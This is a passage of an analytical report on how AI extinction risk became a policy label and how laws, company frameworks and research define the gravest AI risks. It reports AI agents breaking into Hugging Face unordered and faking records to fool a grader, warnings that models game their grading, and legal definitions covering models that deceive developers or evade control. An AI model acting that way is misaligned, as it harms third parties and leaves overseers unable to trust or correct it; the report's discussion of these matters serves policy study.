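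The statement was deliberately short. Hendrycks told Roose (2023), for *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that the aim was to unite experts who disagreed about the particular risks or remedies, and that a menu of 30 proposals "dilutes the message". The sentence gives no probability, date, cause or remedy, so people who feared an engineered virus and people who feared a machine takeover could both sign it. The phrase "a global priority" also leaves open how much money or attention the problem should get, and at whose expense.

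The sentence is specific about the outcome, though. Like Critch and Krueger's 2020 definition, it covers only extinction, not a permanent takeover in which people survive.

More than 350 people initially signed the statement, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Meta's leaders did not. Eric Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the 2009 panel, also signed and were now publicly calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a priority. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble said that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. Hendrycks described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had worried in private.

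The comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war probably mattered as much as the word "extinction". When a car's brakes are faulty, a regulator can order a recall, a court can award damages, and the manufacturer pays. A natural pandemic has no manufacturer, and nuclear war is a matter for states. People who think of AI in those terms will look to heads of government, treaties and intelligence agencies, and may forget that a few companies are choosing to build the systems. Gebru and colleagues had already criticized the March letter for drawing attention away from those companies.

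The nuclear comparison doesn't necessarily favor companies, however. Private firms may not sell nuclear weapons, and Hendrycks wanted an international effort on the scale of the one against nuclear war. The faulty-product comparison also doesn't fit extinction, the case the statement was about, because no one would be left to recall the product. The Center for AI Safety, which organized the statement, did support one remedy used for faulty products. In a newsletter a week later, it backed making developers legally liable for harm, a proposal it took from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry.

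The comparison is weakest where it suggests that the three dangers are similarly severe, since nuclear war and pandemics are existential risks only in their most extreme forms.

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quickly shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully". The newsletter also pointed to a change in Washington, where the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction a few months earlier but a new federal research plan now called for work on existential risk. The White House had published that plan a week before the statement, so the statement can't have caused it.

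### The word "frontier"

"Existential" is an awkward basis for policy because it describes an outcome that nobody has observed. Officials needed a more concrete category. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) offered them "frontier AI", defined as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples of such abilities were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing personalized disinformation, carrying out very damaging cyberattacks, and evading human control. Some of the 24 co-authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

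The word "could" is important in this definition. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that models then in use didn't yet appear to have such abilities. But they thought regulators should assume that the next generation might, since nobody could predict when a model would acquire them or be sure of noticing. They proposed safety standards, reporting to the government and possibly licences, and said governments should urgently address the risks of current systems as well. They admitted that their definition wasn't precise enough for a law.

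The British government adopted the term "frontier AI" for its summit but left danger out of the definition, classing models only by how their capabilities compared with those of other models. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a guide to the event, defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. If "today" means 2023, many unremarkable models now qualify. If it means the present, a model stops qualifying once enough better ones appear, even though it is as dangerous as before.

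The term has lasted anyway. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report published in November 2026, still defines the frontier by capability rather than by a fixed amount of computing power. Its definition also includes agents, groups of agents and robots built on such models, and lets the boundary move with the tools and permissions people give them. This fits the causal test better, because a coding agent's access matters as much as its ability.

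### Bletchley

A week before the summit, Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction sentence in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He called the complete loss of human control one of the "most unlikely but extreme cases", told people not to lose sleep over it, and acknowledged that some experts think it will never happen. Much like Price, he argued that leaders still had to act because the consequences would be so serious. He added that many of the biggest developers were giving the warning themselves. But he saw no reason to rush into regulation, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. He announced an AI Safety Institute that would test models.

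The UK government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its guide to the summit defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and reducing harms of any kind from AI, but limited the agenda to misuse and loss of control. It left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other international bodies and to national governments. Narrowing the agenda seemed reasonable, since about 100 people can't discuss everything in two days, but it meant that the first global summit on AI safety left out most of the harm that AI was known to have done.

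In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participating governments listed fairness, bias, privacy and accountability among issues that were "critically important", then turned to the "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, whether deliberate or unintentional, and mentioned problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". They did not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

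| | Pause letter, March | Extinction statement, May | Bletchley Declaration, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravest outcome named | Machines replace people, or people lose control of civilization | Human extinction | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Ordinary harms | Propaganda and lost jobs, in the same paragraph | None | Bias, privacy and others, in a separate paragraph |
| Request or promise | A halt of at least six months | Priority for the problem, with no measures | Shared research, safety testing and more summits |
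| Who signed | 27,565 people by 5 May, few of them from leading laboratories | More than 350 people at first, including three heads of leading laboratories | 28 countries and the EU |

Dropping "existential" softened the tone and also removed the condition of permanence, since a catastrophe can be temporary. The governments had agreed on something closer to a global catastrophic risk from a particular class of models. The declaration does not explain the choice, but China, the United States, India and Saudi Arabia all had to accept the wording, and it is easier to agree that a cyberattack could be catastrophic than that a machine might end humanity. The ministers' discussion of misuse was also fairly restrained. The *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) record that the latest systems made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers.

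More than 100 organizations, including Amnesty International and trade union federations representing tens of millions of workers, had already called the summit a missed opportunity in an open letter (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*). They objected to the summit's focus on "remote 'existential risks'". They wrote that for many people, harm from AI meant being fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan.

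The American vice president, Kamala Harris (2023), made the same complaint in London on the summit's first day. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, she described a young father in prison because of biased face recognition and asked, "is that not existential for his family?" She wanted "AI safety" to cover the full range of harms, a defensible aim that Harding and Kirk-Giannini later argued for at length. But stretching "existential" for this purpose is a mistake, because the word then no longer distinguishes harms that can ruin a family, such as wrongful imprisonment, from harms that endanger humanity. Harris also stretched it to cover mass-casualty attacks, describing biological weapons that could endanger "the lives of millions" as a threat to the existence of humanity.

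### Security, opportunity and the warnings of 2026

By the middle of 2025, officials had largely stopped saying "safety". Britain had held a safety summit, but France named the one it held in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. JD Vance, the new American vice president, said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Within days, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, not bias. In June, the United States turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

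This did little to reassure critics who had hoped that less talk of extinction would bring more attention to discrimination. Sunak had promised that the British institute would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. After it was renamed, the institute continued to work on extreme risks but dropped its work on bias. The word "security" kept most of the severity test, since biological weapons still counted, but no longer suggested that AI itself might be the threat. The institute still tested models for signs that humans could lose control of them.

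Public warnings from inside the field intensified again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger put the risk at above 10% within a decade. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, or two nines of reliability in Hendrycks and Mazeika's terms. In November, Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worried that training rewards models for high scores rather than helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

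Christiano, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* ten years earlier, was now describing reward hacking, one of its five problems, as a route to takeover. His term "high" is hard to compare with Hubinger's figure, but he did give a date, so people will be able to check his warning by the end of 2029, unlike the 2023 statement.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Sunak had treated loss of control as remote, but Burnham warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point where it would improve itself without human direction, as Good had predicted in 1965. Both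 men put international agreement ahead of a British law.

### Why the label spread

Many of the people who gave these warnings were probably sincere, and were alarmed because AI was improving faster than they expected. Hinton had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but in May 2023 he lowered his estimate to 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. He gave up his job, and Selman and Horvitz reversed the emphasis of their own panel. People who only wanted publicity would have had easier ways to get it, though none of this proves that the warnings were right. The idea also had no commercial origin, since Turing and Wiener raised it long before the AI companies existed.

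Others suspect that companies promote the label out of self-interest. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) gives two versions of this argument. Its columnist Brian Merchant thought that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served the marketing strategy of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presumably because a product that could end the world must be very powerful. The writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected that the warnings were linked to executives' calls for regulation, and pointed out that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque. Facebook had earlier asked for rules and was then included in the discussions when legislators wrote them.

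There is evidence that AI companies had the motive and opportunity to use extinction warnings to their advantage. Altman supported licences for makers of the most advanced models, which could have kept out smaller competitors. Employees of leading companies helped define "frontier AI", and Sunak cited developers' warnings as a reason to act. Musk signed the open letter calling for a pause and was then reported to be backing a rival to ChatGPT. His foundation was a major donor to the institute that organized the letter, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, and Mitchell argued that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters.

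The clearest evidence of the executives' motives is what they chose to sign. A six-month pause would have delayed the leading laboratories and cost them money, and few people who worked there signed the letter calling for one. Three of their chief executives did sign the May statement, which committed them to nothing. This could mean that they wanted attention without restrictions, but it could also mean that they were frightened and thought a competitor would carry on if they stopped.

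The self-interest theory also doesn't easily explain why some companies behaved differently. Meta's leaders had a similar commercial interest in making AI look powerful, but they didn't sign. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, told O'Brien that talk of extinction was harmful to practical policy work, though a smaller company would also have reason to dislike licences. By July 2025 Hinton was complaining that many people at big companies downplayed the danger in public, as Kumar (2025) reported in *'The people who control AI are oligarchs'*. This was one man's impression, and he praised Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as an exception, but the marketing theory predicts the opposite. Self-interest explains the executives' choices in 2023 fairly well, but it barely explains why hundreds of professors also signed.

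The simplicity of a message about survival has the most direct evidence behind it, because Hendrycks described the strategy himself. A short sentence let people with different fears and motives appear together, and a prime minister could read it out in a few seconds. The pause letter collected far more signatures despite being several paragraphs long, so simplicity wasn't needed to attract large numbers. But the short statement gained the support of people, including the executives, who would never have agreed to a list of demands. It is impossible to tell how much of its influence came from the wording and how much from the names of those who signed.

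None of the three explanations accounts for why officials moved away from the warnings in 2025. Models kept improving that year, the companies still had products to sell, and the message was no more complicated than before. The obvious difference was the new administration in Washington, which took office in January and regarded AI mainly as a race to win.

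## How laws and official reports define the gravest AI risks

While governments were dropping the word "safety" from the names of summits and institutes, legislators were writing duties for companies that build the most capable models and defining the risks those duties covered. None of the definitions in the main laws contains the word "existential". The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk", while California and New York use "catastrophic risk". Neither term requires the harm to affect all of humanity or be permanent, so a risk can qualify even if it falls well outside the existential box in Bostrom's grid.

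A 2022 US federal act on global catastrophic risks defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. The act requires federal agencies to assess such dangers and plan for them, but it doesn't require anything of AI companies.

### The European definition

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes products that other firms build on a model.

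High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. That is as much a moving target as the British government's definition of "frontier AI", so the Act adds a test that is easier to check. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is

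$$C\approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes about $9\times10^{24}$ operations and falls just below the line. With 20 trillion tokens it takes $1.2\times10^{25}$ and falls above it.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold as technology improves. In November 2025 CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, called the threshold "outdated" and wanted it raised, according to Euronews (2025). The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the threshold at $10^{25}$.

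Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it is only indirect evidence of danger, because it doesn't show whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and as training methods improve, developers can get a more capable model from the same number of operations.

The European definition does not specify a number of deaths. The examples in *Recital 110* of the Act's explanatory preamble range from major accidents and models that copy themselves to disinformation and "harmful bias and discrimination". One phrase about unintended problems of control closely follows the wording of the Bletchley Declaration. The recital also includes a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city", which would be a local harm in Bostrom's terms.

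The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is more specific. The Code gives companies that make general-purpose AI (GPAI) a voluntary way to meet their obligations under the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks.

| Named risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Helping to bring about attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier to obtain |
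| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Helping to bring about large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |

The second entry, loss of control, is close to the causal test because the possible sources listed in the Code include misalignment, self-replication, deception, resistance to goal changes and power-seeking.

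Permanence has a smaller role in the Code, which takes the essential characteristics of a systemic risk from the Act and lists "difficult or impossible to reverse" only as a contributing one. That phrase covers both damage that would take extraordinary effort to repair and damage that nobody could ever repair, a distinction the severity test depends on.

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four, and the Code's examples include risks to privacy and non-discrimination. An ordinary machine-learning harm can therefore be a systemic risk under the EU's definition if it is specific to the most capable models and its effects are large enough.

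### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's first attempt at a law on these risks, SB 1047, would have made companies legally liable for harm. In *AI going rogue?* (2026), Bareis, Ackerl and Heil write that the Center for AI Safety helped draft the bill and that it was framed in alarmist terms. They report critics' complaint that such proposals steer American policy towards speculative threats and away from existing problems. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several state bills after the veto put more weight on transparency and less on liability.

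One of those bills, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on or use of a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

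- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight, either in a cyberattack or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

If $n$ is the number of people killed or seriously injured and $D$ is the property damage, the severity part of the definition is

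$$n>50\quad\text{or}\quad D>\$1\text{ billion}$$

Exceptions cover information otherwise publicly accessible in much the same form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage. This is sensible, since bad news can erase a billion dollars of a large company's market value in minutes.

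A frontier model is one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the European figure. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that about five to eight companies are covered. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

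New York's RAISE Act originally used a different standard, "critical harm", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced that text with the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's. The amended law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

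The threshold of 50 people has no obvious scientific basis. An earlier draft of SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, set it at more than 100. Halving the number made the law apply to smaller disasters, but didn't reflect a discovery about AI.

### Company policies and the International AI Safety Report

AI companies' policies set much higher thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It rates a model's capability as "High" if the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, in 2023, used a similar scale of deaths and damage, and graded models by AI Safety Levels based on the biosafety levels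 of laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

An attack that killed 60 people could be catastrophic under California law without being severe under OpenAI's definition. A company can use one standard for its internal decisions and comply with another in its reports to the state, so anyone who reads that a company has found no "severe" or "catastrophic" risk needs to check which definition it used.

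The European Code leaves companies to define their own risk tiers, and some of the definitions are not very informative. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample policy, describes the unacceptable tier as the level at which a risk "would be unacceptable, without adequate safety and security measures". This is circular, though the policy also lists test results and the scale and probability of harm among the grounds for a decision.

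Most company policies have no trigger for discrimination. The two exceptions Silva found are NVIDIA's policy, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and refers such cases to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory results from ordinary, non-malicious use. Silva objects that a model that systematically disadvantaged Black job applicants would not trigger any safeguard under the other policies. This describes those policies fairly, though the companies could have other rules against discrimination.

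The second International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and which was published in February 2026, groups risks by how the harm comes about. Its three categories are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and none requires a minimum level of harm. Loss of control counts as a malfunction, as does ordinary unreliability. The report uses "systemic risks" for broad effects of AI on society, such as lost jobs. In EU law the term also covers biological attacks and loss of control, which the report classes as malicious use and malfunction.

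### Bills in Congress

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, House members from different parties, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill was the core of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft they had released seven weeks earlier. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports.

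The discussion draft's definitions resembled the states', but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies some differences. Unlike the state laws, the draft did not require a catastrophic risk to involve a single incident. It also did not require a critical safety incident to involve death, injury or loss of property, but it left out models that deceive their developers to avoid monitoring.

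A separate bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants to prevent "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In October, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* used the phrase "catastrophic risks and other AI harms". The phrase distinguishes catastrophic risks from other harms, and the framework would address both.

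By early December there were three major proposals, none of them law. Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

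If the government could block models, the definition of danwould matter far more than it does now. In California, a company that disagrees with the state about whether a risk is catastrophic may have to rewrite a document. Under any of these three bills, it could lose a product, so it would have a strong reason to challenge a vague definition in court.

### Three cases

Suppose a hiring model wrongly rejects 100,000 applicants, an AI-assisted attack kills 60 people, and an AI system escapes its operators' control without injuring anyone. The answers below follow the most natural reading of the definitions.

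| Definition | Hiring model | Attack | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU systemic risk | Probably not, because unfair rejection doesn't need a highly capable model | Yes, if the risk is specific to highly capable models, as with expert help on a biological weapon | Yes, if a highly capable general-purpose model is involved, since loss of control is a named risk |
| EU serious incident | Yes, if the rejections broke laws that protect fundamental rights | Yes, if the AI system led to the deaths, since one death is enough | No, unless it caused some other listed harm |
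| Catastrophic risk, California and New York | No | Yes, but only by one of the three routes | Only if more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage was a foreseeable and material risk |
| Critical safety incident, California and New York | No | Yes, if the attack was a catastrophic risk come true | Only if the model deceived its developer and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| OpenAI's severe harm | No | No | No |
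| Existential risk | No | No | Only if it could end in a permanent loss of control over humanity's future |

The hiring model would fail California's test even if its errors were very expensive, because rejecting an applicant isn't one of the three routes. If each rejected applicant lost $11,000 in pay, the total would be $1.1 billion. But a court might also not treat wages from a job somebody never got as lost property, and the rejections would probably not count as a single incident.

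Whether an attack qualifies depends on what the AI did. It would qualify if a frontier model gave expert help with a nerve agent, but not if a gunman used the same model to choose a crowded place and plan his escape, even if the same number of people died. A cyberattack on a hospital would qualify if the model ran it without meaningful human oversight, but probably not if a criminal directed each step. The European definition still covers the risk of an attack directed by a criminal, because the Code doesn't require the model to act alone.

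Of the three cases, the escape is closest to the usual story about existential risk, and it is the one on which the laws differ most. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury. The provision on deception covers some escapes that cause no casualties, but only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to bring out such behaviour. A model that escaped through an unsecured route without using deception would not qualify under that provision.

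OpenAI's agents raised this problem in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face in a cyberattack that no person had ordered. Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign of a billion dollars in damage. But the agents also worked on faking records to fool a grader. The state could argue that the grader was part of OpenAI's monitoring, and the company could reply that it only marked a test and that fooling it didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The federal discussion draft would have avoided at least the argument about casualties.

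The EU's AI Act is unclear about whether it covers a model that escapes before release. Article 3 excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before they put them on the market, but Recital 110 describes systemic risks as arising "along the entire lifecycle of the model". The laws of California and New York are clearer because they require large developers to assess risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

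### Why lawmakers count casualties

A court could establish that 51 people were seriously injured much more easily than it could establish that an event had "permanently and drastically" curtailed humanity's potential, because permanence depends on the future and philosophers disagree about what that potential is. Companies also need to know when a duty applies to them. SB 53 takes this into account in its definition of a frontier model, which is based on computing power. When the state reviews that definition each year, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check.

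Liability has a more basic problem. It deters companies by making them pay for the harm they cause, but a company can't pay more than it has. If a disaster has probability $p$ and would cost $L$, and the company's assets and insurance come to $W$, the most it can expect to pay is

$$p\,\min(L,W)$$

A 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster has an expected harm of $100 billion. A company worth $1 trillion could pay no more than it is worth, so its expected payment would be at most $10 billion, a tenth of the expected harm. After human extinction it would pay nothing, since there would be no claimant, court or company left. The law can therefore help prevent an existential catastrophe only by acting beforehand, through safety plans, inspections or limits on what companies may build.

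The state laws do act before harm occurs, though gently. Their main tool is the published safety plan, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* places at the centre of an emerging consensus on regulation. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of the large developers. A fine of that size would hardly deter a company from taking a profitable risk, although bad publicity or a whistleblower might.

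An AI takeover that killed everyone would exceed SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, so the risk of one also counts as catastrophic under the California law if it is foreseeable and material. The legislature named loss of control among its reasons for passing the law, but the law puts human extinction in the same category as a chemical attack on one train.

A low threshold also has a practical advantage, because an agency can learn from an incident that injures 60 people. If it waited for existential catastrophes, it would never receive a useful report. The weakness of SB 53 is that it requires reports of only some incidents that injure nobody, though these may be the most useful warnings.

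### What a threshold leaves out

Harm that builds up slowly may never reach the threshold. Suppose an AI adviser causes one extra death a week for ten years. About 520 people would die, ten times California's threshold, but no single incident would come near it. The single-incident requirement also excludes most of what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk, as well as the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Dropping the words "single incident", as the House draft did, would allow deaths to be counted together. The definition would still be hard to apply to a slow decline in people's power over their governments, which may cause no deaths or measurable financial damage.

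The thresholds also don't depend on whether recovery is possible. A cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of equipment counts as a catastrophic risk even if insurers pay and everything is working again by the end of the year. An irreversible takeover gets the same label. A company could write an excellent plan for the cyberattack and a thin one for the takeover because it has much better evidence about cyberattacks, and the definition gives it no reason to do otherwise.

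A permanent AI takeover might not count as catastrophic under the law if it hurt no more than 50 people and left property intact. In practice, the AI systems would probably take over a billion dollars' worth of property, which would meet the threshold because the law counts loss as well as damage. But the event would then qualify because of the lost property, and the permanent loss of self-government would have no bearing on whether it did.

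One fix would be to keep the thresholds and add a second tier for harms that people might be unable to reverse. Regulators could require stronger evidence of safety in that tier, or outside approval before a company trained the model. They would have to judge reversibility in advance, which is difficult, but the European Code already calls for companies to consider it. The Code also defines loss of control by what people can no longer do to a model, which inspectors can test before anyone dies. However, the European approach is vague, because a company and a regulator can easily disagree about whether an impact is "significant".

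### Where the law deals with ordinary harms

The rejected applicants would have to look to other laws. In the United States, employers are subject to anti-discrimination law whether a manager or a program makes the decision. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a hiring process deserves suspicion if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. If a model accepts 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio is

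$$\frac{0.21}{0.30}=0.7$$

and the employer may have to justify the process. This threshold is as countable as California's, but it measures unfairness and not the size of a disaster. It would also do nothing for applicants whom the model rejected at random, since employers are generally free to make bad decisions as long as they don't discriminate.

New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, introduced a separate bill in the New York Legislature to prevent discrimination by algorithms, the *New York artificial intelligence consumer protection act*. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the RAISE Act as unusual because most state AI laws and proposals concern issues such as bias and discrimination.

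The AI Act covers ordinary harms and systemic risks in separate chapters. A hiring tool is a "high-risk" system because of what employers use it for, regardless of how much computing power went into it. Its developer has to manage risks, check the quality of the data and allow for human oversight. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have different duties because of what those models can do. If an employer builds a hiring tool on such a model, both sets of rules can apply.

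Duties for the most capable general-purpose models began in August 2025. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due a year later, but the 2026 amendment postponed them, and AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. This gives some support to the critics who fear that ordinary harms will be addressed later, although Europe's older laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.

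## What studies show about the divide

Critics' fear that ordinary harms will have to wait rests partly on a factual claim that researchers have tried to test, namely that talk of extinction takes up attention those harms need. Researchers have also counted how often the AI ethics and AI safety communities engage with each other, and asked experts how likely a catastrophe is. People often quote the resulting figures, but nearly all of them depend heavily on a study's definitions or the wording of its questions.

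### How often the two communities engage

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. The 1,775 ethics papers are everything that the two main AI ethics conferences have published since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took 1,780 safety papers, including unreviewed preprints, from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and researchers.

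OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna then scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement is how seriously a paper deals with the other field's positions, and integration is how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. The papers fall into four groups, according to whether each score is high (3 or 4) or low (1 or 2). The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.

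| Group | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The main result is that 95.4% of the papers are disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores can't show whether an omission is deliberate. Somebody writing about noisy training labels has little reason to bring up discrimination or extinction. A quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers refer to the other field, but most of those still count as disengaged because the reference is brief. We can't tell whether 95.4% is unusual without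 a figure for another pair of neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and robotics.

The disputes that newspapers covered heavily in 2023 make up less than 1% of this literature. Ethics researchers wrote roughly four-fifths of the confrontational papers, and some of these researchers argue that worries about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack.

The language model's scores are a weak point. To check them, the two researchers scored 272 papers themselves: the 172 that the model had first put in one of the three small groups, and 100 chosen at random from the rest. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

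$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often two raters agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The first comparison gave 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is mediocre. The researchers then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found the reasons convincing, and kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62. Those higher figures are no longer an independent check.

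The sample of 100 is also small for its purpose. If the model had misclassified 2% of the disengaged papers, the sample could easily contain no errors, but about 67 papers would be in the wrong group, which is more than the whole bridging group.

### Who writes with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (December 2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller filtered 102,329 papers from 12 conferences down to 6,442 on safety or ethics. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers.

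The method produces some of that separation. Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and classified each paper by which list it matched. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" on the ethics list, so two papers on the same problem can end up in different categories because of one word. They then categorized each author by that author's papers. A paper that two people write together pushes both towards the same category, so some clustering would appear even if researchers picked their co-authors at random. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the categories among authors, which removes this effect from the comparison network but not from the real one.

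Some of Roytburg and Miller's other results suggest a milder divide. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had matched keywords from both lists. They also counted how many pairs of authors are within five steps of each other, where one step is a shared paper. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics author were that close, compared with 21.5% when the categories were shuffled. But the figure for pairs of ethics authors was 15.0%, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer, on average, to safety researchers than to each other.

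Roytburg and Miller call the links between AI safety and AI ethics fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields. The figure is still 52.9% when the categories are shuffled, so most of this concentration comes from a few prolific authors who connect much of the network, rather than from the split between safety and ethics.

### What each community studies

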